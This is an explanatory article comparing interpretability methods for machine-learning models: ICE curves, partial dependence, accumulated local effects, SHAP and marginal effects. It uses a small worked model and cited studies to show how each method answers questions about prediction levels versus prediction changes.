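# Explaining prediction levels or prediction changes: ICE, partial dependence, ALE and SHAP compared with marginal effects

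## Two kinds of question about a model's predictions

A trained machine-learning model for tabular data is a function that takes a row of values and returns a prediction. For example, it might take a patient's age, weight and blood pressure and return the probability that the patient will develop diabetes. The inputs are the model's features, and the function, written f, is its prediction function. If the model sorts cases into classes, f returns the score or probability of one chosen class.

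Nobody can understand a large prediction function just by reading it. A random forest averages the output of many decision trees, and a neural network may need millions of multiplications for a single prediction. Statisticians and computer scientists have therefore developed methods that treat the model as a black box, changing the feature values and recording the resulting predictions. These methods are model-agnostic, which means they work the same way for any kind of model. The best known include individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, partial dependence (PD), accumulated local effects (ALE) and SHAP values. Marginal effects come from applied statistics and were adopted in machine learning more recently.

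People describe all of these methods as showing the "effect" of a feature. Yet two of them can give quite different numbers for the same feature in the same model, even when both calculations are correct. This is often because they answer different questions.

### Scope, effect and importance

An explanation can concern one observation, a subgroup or the whole data set. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023), in *fmeffects*, call these the local, regional and global levels, and point out that each wider level requires more averaging of local results. Averaging can hide differences between observations. If losing weight lowers the predicted risk of half the patients and raises that of the other half by the same amount, the global average change is zero, even though every patient's predicted risk changes.

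A feature's effect also differs from its importance. *Marginal effects for non-linear prediction functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature effect as the direction and magnitude of a change in the predicted outcome due to a change in feature values. In that paper, importance indicates how relevant the feature is to the model. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature's values among the observations and measures how the model's performance changes. A high score for weight would show that the model relies on it, but not whether predicted risk rises or falls as weight increases.

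Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions above, so the terms don't reliably show what a method computes. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, calls the method's outputs importance values. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes the same outputs as feature effects that sum to the prediction.

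### A patient at 18%

Suppose a model predicts that a patient has an 18% risk of diabetes, and the average prediction over all patients in the data is 10%. Her doctor might ask why her predicted risk is so high. This is a level question, meaning a question about the value of a prediction, and the answer has to account for the 8 percentage points above the average. "What does the model predict for someone who weighs 80 kg?" is a simpler level question. A local attribution is the share of one prediction credited to a feature, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) gives the usual wording of the question behind it: "which features drove this prediction?"

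The patient herself might ask what the model would predict if she weighed 5 kg less. This is a change question. It changes one input by a stated amount from its current value, and the answer is the difference between the two predictions. *Model Interpretation*, a chapter in the handbook for the R package mlr3, lists such questions among the reasons for interpreting models, as a way to understand and control individual predictions. The 5 kg figure comes from Scholbeck and colleagues, who suggest that losing 5 kg might produce noticeable physiological changes where losing 1 kg would not, so the answer could inform advice to a patient.

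A change question must specify a feature, a direction and a distance, while a level question must specify a reference to compare the prediction with. Eighteen per cent is high compared with the average for all patients, but it might be low compared with the average for patients of her age, and the explanation would then have to account for a shortfall. The change question doesn't depend on the average, because 5 kg less gives the same new prediction whoever the other patients are.

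One can also reverse a change question by fixing the desired prediction and looking for the smallest change in feature values that reaches it. This gives a counterfactual explanation, which Löwe and colleagues describe as the reverse of a marginal effect.

### Why one coefficient used to be enough

For a long time the two questions hardly needed separate names, because the standard model was linear regression:

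f(x) = β0 + β1·x1 + β2·x2 + … + βp·xp

This function has no interactions, meaning that the effect of one feature never depends on the value of another. If feature j changes by h, subtracting the old prediction from the new one cancels every other term and leaves βj·h, which is the same for every patient.

The level question leads back to the same coefficient. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, define the contribution of a feature value as the prediction minus the prediction one would expect if that value were unknown. Again the other terms cancel, which leaves

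βj·(xj − E[Xj])

where E[Xj] is the average of feature j. This quantity also goes by the name "situational importance", which they trace to Achen's 1982 book on regression. Added up over all the features, these contributions give exactly the prediction minus the average prediction. According to *Methods Overview*, someone who does this sum for a linear regression has already computed its Shapley values, the quantities on which SHAP rests.

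Suppose the model is linear, with a coefficient of 0.3 percentage points per kilogram, and the patient weighs 95 kg where the average is 75 kg. Weight then contributes 0.3 × 20 = 6 of the 8 points by which her prediction exceeds the average, and losing 5 kg would lower her prediction by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. Both results use the same coefficient, so anyone who knows the average weight can calculate one from the other.

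They can still look very different. For a patient who weighs exactly 75 kg, the contribution of weight is zero, but losing 5 kg would still add the same 1.5 points. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give a similar example with the function f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 4, where both inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x1 = 1/2 and x2 = 1/3 the contributions are +1 and −1, so the prediction is 4, exactly the average, and there is no overall difference from the average to explain. Raising x1 by half a unit would still raise the prediction by 1.

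### What goes wrong when the function bends

Logistic regression is the mildest case. It is linear in the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability) but not in the risk itself. If each kilogram adds 0.1 to the log-odds, losing 5 kg subtracts 0.5. For a patient at 50% risk, this lowers the risk to about 37.8%, a drop of about 12 points. For a patient at 5%, it lowers the risk to about 3.1%, a drop of just under 2 points. The coefficient is the same for both patients, so it is no longer enough to tell how much losing 5 kg changes the risk. Scholbeck and colleagues note that in such models even a linear term has a non-linear effect on the predicted outcome, and that this effect varies across the feature space. The level question is affected too, because the number of points that being 20 kg above average contributes now depends on the patient's other features.

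More flexible models have no such coefficient. Cook, Gupton and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Dependence Functions and Shapley Values*, simulated 3,000 observations from a straight-line relationship in which the true slopes of the first three features were 1, −2 and 10. Ordinary regression recovered these slopes almost exactly. A gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees, learned a function that flattened out towards the ends of each feature's range, with average slopes of about 0.62, −1.55 and 8.68. The prediction function of such a model can therefore be curved even where the underlying relationship is straight, and Cook and colleagues warn that average slopes do not describe it fully.

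Interactions cause a different problem, which Oh (2026) illustrates in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* with a model of medical insurance costs. The paper separates the effect of smoking on its own from its effect in combination with a person's other features. Smoking had a large effect on its own. The part due to interaction changed sign at a body-mass index of 30, so the other features strengthen the effect of smoking on one side of that value and weaken it on the other, which a single number for smoking cannot show.

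A smaller example from Štrumbelj and Kononenko probably shows most clearly that the two questions can have completely different answers. Their function returns 1 if at least one of x1 and x2 equals 1, and 0 otherwise. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average prediction is 0.75. When both inputs are 1, the prediction is 1. Changing either input alone to 0 leaves the prediction at 1, because the other input is still 1. Older general methods, which varied one feature at a time, therefore gave both features a contribution of zero.

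Štrumbelj and Kononenko call this undesirable, and they are right about the level question, because the prediction lies 0.25 above the average and no feature gets credit for it. They instead vary all subsets of features, which leads to the Shapley value. But zero is the correct answer to the change question "what if x1 alone were switched off?", and spreading the 0.25 over the two features would be wrong there. No improvement in the method can remove this conflict, because the two questions have different correct answers.

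### Where the distinction comes from

The terms "prediction levels" and "prediction changes" come from Scholbeck and colleagues. Economists, psychologists and medical researchers had long used marginal effects to interpret regression models. Scholbeck and colleagues extended them to arbitrary prediction functions with the forward marginal effect (FME), which is the prediction after moving one or more features by chosen steps, minus the prediction before. They write that FMEs interpret a model in terms of changes in its predictions, while most methods do so in terms of levels. Löwe and colleagues, who describe the software for computing FMEs, list ICE, PD, ALE and Shapley values as methods that explain levels. They add that LIME, which fits a simple model around one observation and reports its coefficients, can also explain changes.

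Cook and colleagues, writing from an economics perspective, had similarly observed that machine-learning papers traditionally show partial dependence in levels, while a regression coefficient is a slope, so one has to take differences along the curve to get something like a coefficient.

The classification is useful but has little support so far. Both papers give it about a sentence in a discussion of related work, and it comes from researchers who are proposing one of the methods it classifies. It also fits awkwardly with their own terminology. Scholbeck and colleagues define a feature effect as a change in prediction, then list ICE, PD, ALE and SHAP among the most common techniques for determining feature effects. Other authors depart further from the classification. *Feature Effects*, a chapter of a course from LMU Munich, defines the term in the same way and lists ICE, PD and ALE under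 it without mentioning levels. *Methods Overview* describes an ICE curve as showing how changing a feature changes predictions, and Oh describes PD, ICE and ALE in much the same way.

This disagreement arises because the level methods also involve differences in predictions. The height of an ICE curve is a prediction, so the vertical gap between two points on it is a change in prediction, and Scholbeck and colleagues show that an FME is such a gap. ALE starts with small finite differences, as the Munich course's slides on *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* describe, then averages them and adds them up. The Shapley value is also an average of changes in the expected prediction, where each change comes from learning one more feature value.

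"Level" and "change" are best read as describing the number a method reports, not what the method computes it from. On that reading, the label leaves open whether someone can recover the change they care about from the reported number. With an ICE curve, they can do so by subtraction. The other methods need to be examined one at a time.

### A model small enough to work by hand

A function with two features is enough for that:

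f(x1, x2) = 4·x1 − x1² + x1·x2

It stands in for a fitted model. The square makes it bend and the product makes the features interact, so it has both of the properties that break the linear case. There are four observations:

| Observation | x1 | x2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The mean prediction is 15/4 = 3.75. C and D are both 2.25 above it, so they can't be told apart by their predictions alone, but they lie at different places on the function. With x2 fixed at 1, the function rises until x1 = 2.5 and then falls, so C is just before the peak and D is just past it. The feature x2 appears only in the product, so it has no influence on the prediction when x1 is 0 and more influence as x1 gets larger.

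The features are also strongly correlated, with a coefficient of about 0.89. Low values of x1 occur with x2 = 0 and high values with x2 = 1. Only four of the eight possible combinations of the observed values occur. For example, x1 = 3 never occurs with x2 = 0. The formula still predicts 3 for that combination, and a real fitted model would also return a number, but it would be extrapolating, which means predicting in a region where it had little or no training data.

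## Tracing a prediction across one feature's values: ICE and partial dependence

The most direct way to find out how a model responds to a feature is to change that feature's value, keep the other features fixed and record the new prediction. Doing this at many values for one observation gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The average of all the observations' curves is the partial dependence (PD) curve. The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed PD in 2001. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) later plotted the individual curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* because the average can hide large differences between them.

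### How to compute the curves

For a data set with n observations, the procedure is:

1. Choose a grid of m values for the feature.
2. Take one observation and make m copies of it, writing a different grid value into each copy.
3. Pass the copies to the model and plot the m predictions against the grid values. The line through them is that observation's ICE curve.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every observation.
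5. At each grid value, average the heights of the n curves. The line through these averages is the PD curve.

Write v for a grid value and cᵢ for the values that observation i has on all the other features. Then

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, cᵢ)

PD(v) = (1/n) · [f(v, c₁) + f(v, c₂) + … + f(v, cₙ)]

A single ICE curve also goes by the name "ceteris paribus curve", as in *midr* (2025), because everything except one feature stays the same.

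ICE requires n × m model calls per feature, for n observations and m grid values. PD requires the same calls, and averaging the results adds almost no computation. Goldstein and colleagues' original algorithm uses every observed value of the feature as a grid point, so 1,000 observations require a million calls. A grid of 20 values reduces that to 20,000. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual ways to choose a smaller grid: evenly spaced values, randomly chosen observed values, or quantiles. Quantiles put most of the grid points where most of the data are, while an evenly spaced grid may put half its points in a range that holds only a handful of observations.

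### The curves of the small model

For f(x1, x2) = 4·x1 − x1² + x1·x2 and the grid 0, 1, 2, 3, computing ICE curves for the four observations takes 16 model calls. A and B share a curve because both have x2 = 0, and C and D share one because both have x2 = 1.

| | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 | x1 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curve of A and B (x2 = 0) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| ICE curve of C and D (x2 = 1) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
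| PD curve | 0 | 3.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Prediction for the case actually observed there | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The 4 in the top row is what the model would predict for A if A had x1 = 2 and kept its own x2. The height of the PD curve at x1 = 2 is 5, the average of the predictions the model would make if all four observations had x1 = 2 and each kept its own x2. This is easy to confuse with the average prediction among observations that actually have x1 = 2. Only C does, and its prediction is 6.

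The PD curve falls from 5 to 4.5 between x1 = 2 and x1 = 3, but the predictions for the two cases observed there stay at 6 when C moves from 2 to 3 or D moves from 3 to 2. The whole drop comes from A and B, whose curve falls from 4 to 3. Their actual x1 values are 0 and 1, so at this end of the grid the PD average includes the combinations (2, 0) and (3, 0), which never occur in the data.

The choice of grid also affects how the curve looks. The curve for C and D looks flat between 2 and 3 because the grid skips its peak, a prediction of 6.25 at x1 = 2.5. A grid in steps of 0.5 would have included it.

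### What averaging hides

In the small model, the two curves have roughly the same shape. When curves slope in opposite directions, their average can hide an effect completely. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which the outcome fell by 5 for every unit of X2 if X3 was negative, and rose by 5 otherwise. The PD curve for X2 from a gradient boosting model fitted to these data was nearly flat, so a reader who saw only that curve would conclude that X2 hardly matters. The ICE curves rose or fell in nearly straight lines, depending on X3.

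Goldstein and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from a clinical trial, in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. They used BART, a method that adds up many small regression trees, to model depression scores after 15 weeks as a function of treatment and 37 other features. The PD curve for treatment was flat, but switching treatment changed individual patients' predicted scores by anything from −3 to +3 points, almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones. It explained only about 40% of the variance even on its training data, so these differences are worth following up but are not a basis for prescribing.

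Herbinger and colleagues give the example of a model of hourly bike rentals. The effect of the hour of the day differs between working days and other days, but a single PD curve over all days does not show this. They add that ICE curves show that effects differ, but not which other feature is responsible. Colouring the curves by a second feature helps if the analyst guesses the right one, but it helps less as interactions become more complex.

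The plot also becomes hard to read with many observations. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls this the "spaghetti plot" problem and demonstrates it with parabolic ICE curves, some opening upwards and some downwards, whose average is close to zero. If a feature does not interact with the others, its ICE curves all have the same shape and differ only in height, so curves of different shapes rule out additivity. The paper's claim that ICE curves do not indicate whether the underlying function is additive or multiplicative therefore seems too strict about additivity. The kind of interaction that produced the shapes is much harder to identify from a plot.

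### Centred and derivative curves

Differences in height can make differences in shape hard to see. If the small model had an extra term 10·x2, the curve for C and D would start at 10 instead of 0, and most of the plot would be empty space between two lines.

Centred ICE (c-ICE) removes these height differences. The analyst picks a reference value of the feature and subtracts each curve's height at that value from the whole curve, so all the curves pass through zero there. Goldstein and colleagues recommend the smallest or largest observed value as the reference. In the small model the curves already meet at x1 = 0, and the gap between them grows from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 as x1 increases. Without an interaction the gap would stay at zero. In a random forest trained on Boston house prices, the uncentred PD curve for the age of the housing stock was largely flat, but centring the ICE curves showed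 that age raised the predicted price in some districts and lowered it in others, with differences of up to about 14% of the observed price range.

Derivative ICE (d-ICE) plots the slope of each curve instead of its height. In the small model the slope is 4 − 2·x1 for A and B and 5 − 2·x1 for C and D, so the two lines are 1 apart and the interaction is equally strong everywhere. Usually the strength varies across the feature's range. In the Boston model the slopes were close to zero up to an age of about 60 and then split into positive and negative ones. When Goldstein and colleagues coloured the centred curves by number of rooms, the rising ones mostly belonged to districts with larger homes. They also plot the standard deviation of the slopes beneath the d-ICE curves to show where in the feature's range the interaction occurs.

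Predictions from tree-based models change in steps, so they have no useful slope. Goldstein and colleagues' software smooths each ICE curve before differentiating it, so the d-ICE plot of a random forest partly reflects the smoother.

### Putting a number on the spread

Inspecting hundreds of ICE curves for each of 50 features is impractical. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) propose summary numbers for engineers who have to rank design variables in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*. They calculate the standard deviation of the predictions along each ICE curve. The mean of these standard deviations measures how strongly the feature moves predictions, and their spread measures how much that strength depends on the other features. They also correlate each ICE curve with the PD curve to check whether the average is typical of the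 individual curves.

In the small model, the ICE curve for A and B has a standard deviation of 1.73 and the curve for C and D has one of 2.83, so the mean is 2.28. The PD curve's standard deviation is 2.25. Palar and colleagues prove that, for functions built from additive and multiplicative parts, the PD curve's standard deviation can't exceed the ICE mean. A large gap between the two is a sign that effects cancel in the average, but here the gap is only 0.03. The two ICE curves also correlate closely with the PD curve, at 0.98 and 0.99. The PD curve represents the observations very well by these measures, but its fall of 0.5 between 2 and 3 matches neither ICE curve, since one drops by 1 and the other stays level. Measures taken over a whole curve are probably too coarse for a question about one step along it. The method also assumes independent features, which is reasonable when an engineer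 chooses the design points but less so for patient records.

Differences between curves may also be an accident of training. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that apparent differences between patients can come from noise, overfitting or limitations of the data. Goldstein and colleagues offer a test for this, modelled on a police line-up:

1. Fit a model in which the feature cannot interact with the others.
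2. Create artificial outcomes by adding that model's reshuffled errors to its predictions.
3. Retrain the original algorithm on the artificial outcomes and draw the ICE plot.
4. Do this 19 times and hide the real plot among the 19 artificial ones.

If the feature has no interactions, a viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. The real plot was easy to spot in the depression data. The result was much weaker for a neural network predicting white wine quality, where one of the artificial plots for acidity (pH) looked about as irregular as the real one.

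### What a reader can and cannot get from the plots

PD and ICE plots work best for questions about the shape of a response over a range of values, such as at what weight predicted risk starts to climb, and whether it levels off or starts to fall. An ICE plot can also show that only some cases have a threshold. In the clinical example in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, predicted risk rises sharply between chest-pain types 3 and 4 for some patients but not for others.

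The PD curve alone is less reliable for finding thresholds. Suppose predicted risk jumps by 10 points at a body-mass index of 28 for half the patients and at 32 for the other half. The PD curve then has two 5-point jumps, a pattern that no individual patient's curve has.

The change for one particular case is the hardest thing to read off an ICE plot. To find out what losing 5 kg would do for the patient with the 18% risk, her doctor has to pick out her curve among hundreds, find her current weight on it, read two heights and subtract them. The vertical axis covers every patient's predictions, so a difference of one or two percentage points may be smaller than the thickness of the line. Centring the curves doesn't solve this, because it measures every change from one common reference weight rather than from each patient's current weight. A d-ICE plot shows the slope at her current weight,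 which gives the change for 5 kg only if her curve is straight over that range. It is easier to have the computer subtract the two predictions, which gives a forward marginal effect.

She can't use the PD curve to answer her question, because it would give a change of −0.5 for moving C from 2 to 3, when the right answer is 0.

The one exception is a feature with only two values. In the depression trial, a patient's ICE curve for treatment has two points, and the difference between them is the effect of the switch for that patient.

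### Combinations that never occur

Only the point at the observation's actual feature value on each ICE curve represents a real case. The training data may or may not include cases similar to the other points. Löwe and colleagues point out that ICE curves usually cover the feature's entire range, which makes some extrapolation likely.

Goldstein and colleagues therefore mark the observed value on each curve with a dot. In one simulation they left a quarter of the feature space empty, so that X1 and X2 were never both positive. A random forest still produced curves that rose in the empty region, and only the absence of dots showed that there were no data there. In the wine model, the predicted score of many low-alcohol wines first fell as pH increased and then rose. The rising part had no dots, and they think the model had carried over the trend from high-alcohol wines.

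A PD curve has no dots to leave out. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends placing a bar chart of the feature's distribution next to the PD plot, so that clinicians can see where to trust the plot less. It cautions that readers who know little about AI may struggle to connect the two. The bar chart shows only where values of a single feature are sparse, so it would not reveal the problem in the small model, where x1 = 3 does occur and only the combination of x1 = 3 and x2 = 0 is missing.

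The prediction at that missing combination can reverse the direction of the PD curve. Suppose a second model agrees with the first at every combination in the table except (3, 0), where it predicts 6 instead of 3. The two models make identical predictions for all four observations, but the second one's PD curve rises from 5 to 6, while the first one's falls from 5 to 4.5. Real models trained on the same data can differ similarly. Parr and Wilson (2020), in *Partial Dependence through Stratification*, fitted several kinds of model to 10,000 New York apartment listings and plotted rent against the number of bathrooms. The PD curves differed starkly, with staircases for the tree-based models and a straight line for linear regression.

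Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much this distorts PD. They rebuilt each model's predictions by adding its centred PD curves to the mean prediction, then compared the result with the model's actual predictions on held-out data. They prove that if the features are independent, no other sum of one-feature curves approximates the model with a lower mean squared error. This may not hold when features are correlated. For the small model, the PD curves of x1 and x2 add up to −0.25, 3.25, 6.25 and 5.75, while the true predictions are 0, 3, 6 and 6. A curve in x1 alone could have matched all four exactly.

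In simulated data with a correlation of 0.85 between every pair of features, the summed curves reproduced about 90% of the variance in the predictions of tree-based models, but only 54% for a neural network. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but have not tested, that this is because a tree model can only return values within the range it learned from real data, while a neural network's output can fall far outside that range in regions without data.

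### Plots shaped on purpose

A developer can also train a model to have a particular PD curve. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, do this openly to build expert knowledge into neural networks. Their training objective combines the usual prediction error with a penalty for the distance between the network's PD curve and a prescribed one. They tested it on a standard simulated problem with ten features, using training sets of 300, 150 and 50 cases and a test set of 10,000. At all three sizes, the steered networks predicted better than ordinary ones, and their PD curves were closer to the true ones. But if an expert's curve was used in training, a PD plot that matches it is not independent confirmation of the expert's view.

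Developers can also misuse this freedom. Huang and Hooker, writing for the Wharton School about research they published with Xin in 2025, report that a developer can modify an insurance-pricing model so that its PD plot looks neutral on a characteristic such as driver age, while the predictions for real customers stay largely the same. They advise boards and regulators to treat a neutral-looking plot as a starting point and to compare the model's outputs for real groups of customers, such as age bands.

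In the small model, that comparison shows that the fall is spurious, because the observed cases at x1 = 2 and x1 = 3 both have a prediction of 6. But it can't isolate the effect of one feature. Older drivers also tend to have more driving experience, so a difference between age bands mixes the effects of age and experience. Accumulated local effects are designed to avoid this mixing without relying on drivers who don't exist.

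## When features are correlated: accumulated local effects

A marginal plot, or M plot, shows the average prediction at each value of a feature among the observations that have that value. For the insurance model, an M plot of age would mix the effects of age and driving experience, just as comparing age bands does. Partial dependence avoids this mixing but includes drivers who can't exist, such as 20-year-olds with 40 years of experience.

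*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. The final version, with Jingyu Zhu as co-author, appeared in 2020.

### Why both averages mislead

In the small model, the M plot for x1 has heights 0, 3, 6 and 6, which are the predictions for the cases observed at each value. It rises by 3 from B at x1 = 1 to C at x1 = 2, but x2 also changes, from 0 to 1. Raising x2 while x1 is 1 adds 1 to the prediction, and then raising x1 from 1 to 2 adds another 2. The M plot shows all 3 as the effect of x1. Apley compares this to omitted-variable bias in regression, where leaving a feature out of the equation distorts the coefficient of a feature correlated with it.

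PD doesn't mix the two features in this way, but it relies on predictions for combinations absent from the training data. To find out how much this matters, Apley generated 200 observations in which x1 and x2 were almost equal and the outcome was x1 + x2², then fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. At low values of x1 the PD curve was much too high, because it included combinations of low x1 and high x2, where the tree had no data and greatly overestimated the outcome. The M plots for the two features looked nearly the same, although one true effect is a straight line and the other a parabola. The ALE curves were close to both true effects.

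Apley then added noise to the outcome and replaced the tree with a small neural network. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed, with a cross-validated R² between 0.965 and 0.975 against a theoretical value of 0.972. But the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful in many of the 50 repetitions, while the ALE curves were close to the truth in all of them. A good cross-validation score doesn't ensure accurate PD curves, because cross-validation only tests the model where there are data.

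### Computing an ALE curve

The procedure for one feature is:

1. Cut the feature's range into K intervals with end points z₀, z₁, …, z_K.
2. For each observation, find the interval it lies in. Predict once with the feature set to the upper end of that interval and once with it set to the lower end, keeping the other features as they are. Subtract the lower-end prediction from the upper-end one.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
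4. Start from zero at z₀ and add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract a constant, so that the curve averages zero over the observations.

As a formula, with n_k observations in interval k and cᵢ again standing for the other feature values of observation i:

g(z_m) = Σ_{k=1…m} (1/n_k) · Σ_{i in interval k} [f(z_k, cᵢ) − f(z_{k−1}, cᵢ)]

ALE(z_m) = g(z_m) − (mean of g over the observations)

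The subtraction in step 2 keeps out the effects of the other features. For Apley's outcome x1 + x2², the difference across an interval is (z_k + x2²) − (z_{k−1} + x2²) = z_k − z_{k−1}, so x2 cancels. Averaging within intervals keeps the calculation near the data, because a 20-year-old's age changes only slightly.

If the model is smooth, one can let the intervals shrink until the differences become slopes and the sum becomes an integral. This gives the theoretical definition:

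ALE(v) = ∫_{z₀}^{v} E[∂f(z, C)/∂z | X = z] dz − constant

Here X is the feature of interest and C stands for all the others. The expectation is the average slope among cases that actually have X = z. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) points out that taking the derivative removes the other features' main effects, and integrating recovers the main effect of X.

The intervals for the small model are 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3. An observation on a boundary belongs to the interval on its left, except A, which has no interval to its left and so belongs to 0–1.

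| Interval of x1 | Observations | Prediction difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A and B (x2 = 0) | 3 − 0 = 3 for each | 3 |
| 1 to 2 | C (x2 = 1) | 6 − 4 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 | D (x2 = 1) | 6 − 6 = 0 | 0 |

Adding these up gives running totals of 0, 3, 5 and 5. Their mean over the four observations is 13/4 = 3.25, and subtracting it gives the centred curve.

| | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 | x1 = 3 |
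|---|---|---|---|---|
| M plot | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| PD curve | 0 | 3.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| ALE, accumulated | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| ALE, centred | −3.25 | −0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Apley's centring formula gives each observation the value at the right end of its interval, so A counts as 3 instead of 0 and the constant becomes 4. This only shifts the whole curve down by 0.75.

The ALE curve is flat between 2 and 3, where the PD curve falls by half a point, because ALE leaves A and B out of that interval. ALE also doesn't use the prediction at x1 = 3, x2 = 0, so changing the model at that combination doesn't affect the ALE curve, though it reversed the direction of the PD curve. ALE reduces extrapolation but still uses one combination that isn't in the data, x1 = 1 with x2 = 1, to calculate the difference for C.

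ALE also needs less computation than PD. It takes two predictions per observation however many intervals there are, while PD takes one per observation for every grid point. On census data for 30,162 people, Apley's laptop took about 9 seconds to compute an ALE curve with 500 intervals and about 9 minutes to compute a PD curve with 100 grid points. The two methods showed nearly identical effects of age, education and working hours on the predicted chance of earning more than $50,000, so they do not always differ on real data. Merz, Richman and colleagues (2021) note in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles* that the methods agree in theory, apart from a constant, whenever the feature is independent of all the others.

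### Is ALE a level method?

ALE is built entirely from changes, but it is usually classified as a method that explains levels. Published interpretations differ. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, plots ALE curves for job tenure, age and revenue per worker, and interprets their height as the deviation of predicted wages from their average. Merz and colleagues instead describe ALE as measuring how sensitive outputs are to changes in the inputs, and contrast it with their own method, which measures what each feature contributes to a given output level.

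The height of the ALE curve is an unusual kind of level, though. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, add the average prediction to the centred curve to display a main effect. In the small model this gives 3.75 + 1.75 = 5.5 at x1 = 2, which matches neither the model's prediction of 6 for C, the only case observed there, nor the average prediction of 5 if all four observations move there. C's prediction is 2.25 above average. The ALE curve for x1 accounts for 1.75 of that, and x2 and the interaction account for the remaining 0.5.

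The vertical axis therefore justifies calling ALE a "level method", but only the curve's rises and falls have a definite meaning. In *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Grömping (2020) likewise considers the overall level of an ALE plot meaningless.

Those rises and falls are averages over different people in different parts of the curve, so they may not match the change for any one person. Suppose 90 kg and 95 kg are the two ends of one interval, and the ALE curve for weight is 1.5 points lower at 90 kg. Then, for patients in that interval, setting their weight to 90 kg instead of 95 kg lowers the model's prediction by 1.5 points on average. That is a reasonable first guess for the patient with the 18% risk, who weighs 95 kg, but her own change may be larger or smaller.

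The problem gets worse for larger changes in weight. If she asks about losing 25 kg, the answer relies on the part of the curve near 70 kg, which comes from patients of about that weight. They are probably shorter than she is, and losing weight would not change her height.

In the small model, the ALE curve rises by 5 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 3, but moving A across that range raises its prediction by 3, and moving D back across it lowers D's prediction by 6. The 5 is the sum of 3 from A and B, 2 from C and 0 from D, and no observation was moved further than one interval. The difference between two points on the curve holds for every observation only if the feature doesn't interact with the others.

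Zhu and Apley's path ALE makes this visible. It joins individual differences end to end, one from each interval, instead of averaging them, so 30 observations in five intervals give six curves. The six curves coincide unless there are interactions. But each curve combines differences from different observations, so it isn't the ICE curve of any single observation.

### Grömping's objection

Grömping accepts that ALE avoids extrapolation, but argues that it fails in another way when a feature both correlates and interacts with another one. The argument uses the function

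200 + x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2

For any observation, raising x2 by one unit changes the outcome by −0.5 + 0.1·x1, whatever the starting value of x2, so every ICE curve for x2 is a straight line. The PD curve is the average of these lines, so it is also straight. Its slope is 0.5 regardless of the correlation, because the average of x1 is 10.

ALE gives the same line only if x1 and x2 are uncorrelated. If their correlation is −0.9, cases with a low x2 tend to have a high x1 and hence a steep slope. The slope of the ALE curve is 0.86 at x2 = 40 and 0.14 at x2 = 60. With a correlation of +0.9, these two slopes are swapped. So the curve flattens in the first data set and steepens in the second, even though the function is the same in both and is linear in x2 for every case.

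The small model's ALE curve has the same defect. Without the product x1·x2, the accumulated ALE curve would be 0, 3, 4 and 3. The product adds 0, 0, 1 and 2, a contribution with a kink at x1 = 1. It adds no kink to any ICE curve, since it contributes nothing for A and B and a straight line for C and D.

Apley had anticipated this and defended it using the example of the function x1·x2, where both features have mean zero and correlation ρ. PD gives a main effect of zero for x1, while ALE gives a parabola proportional to ρ·(x1² − 1). Apley argues that if ρ is large and positive, raising x1 tends to raise the prediction where x1 is positive and lower it where x1 is negative, so the parabola may well be more informative than a flat line. In any case, nobody should interpret main effects alone when there are strong interactions. Grömping replies that the same argument would also justify the M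 plot, which everybody rejects, and concludes that ALE plots are "defective".

Grömping's algebra is right, so a bend in an ALE curve does not prove that the model's response bends for any individual. Some descriptions of ALE leave this out. *Interpretable Machine Learning and Statistical Inference with Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* (2026), the manual of an R package, includes the claim that interactions do not affect ALE values, but in the small model they do. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023), which describes the package, also lists a clean decomposition of the model as an advantage of ALE over PD and SHAP. Apley proves that the ALE components add up exactly to the prediction function, but how much of a product such as x1·x2 ends up in the main effects depends on the correlation in the data.

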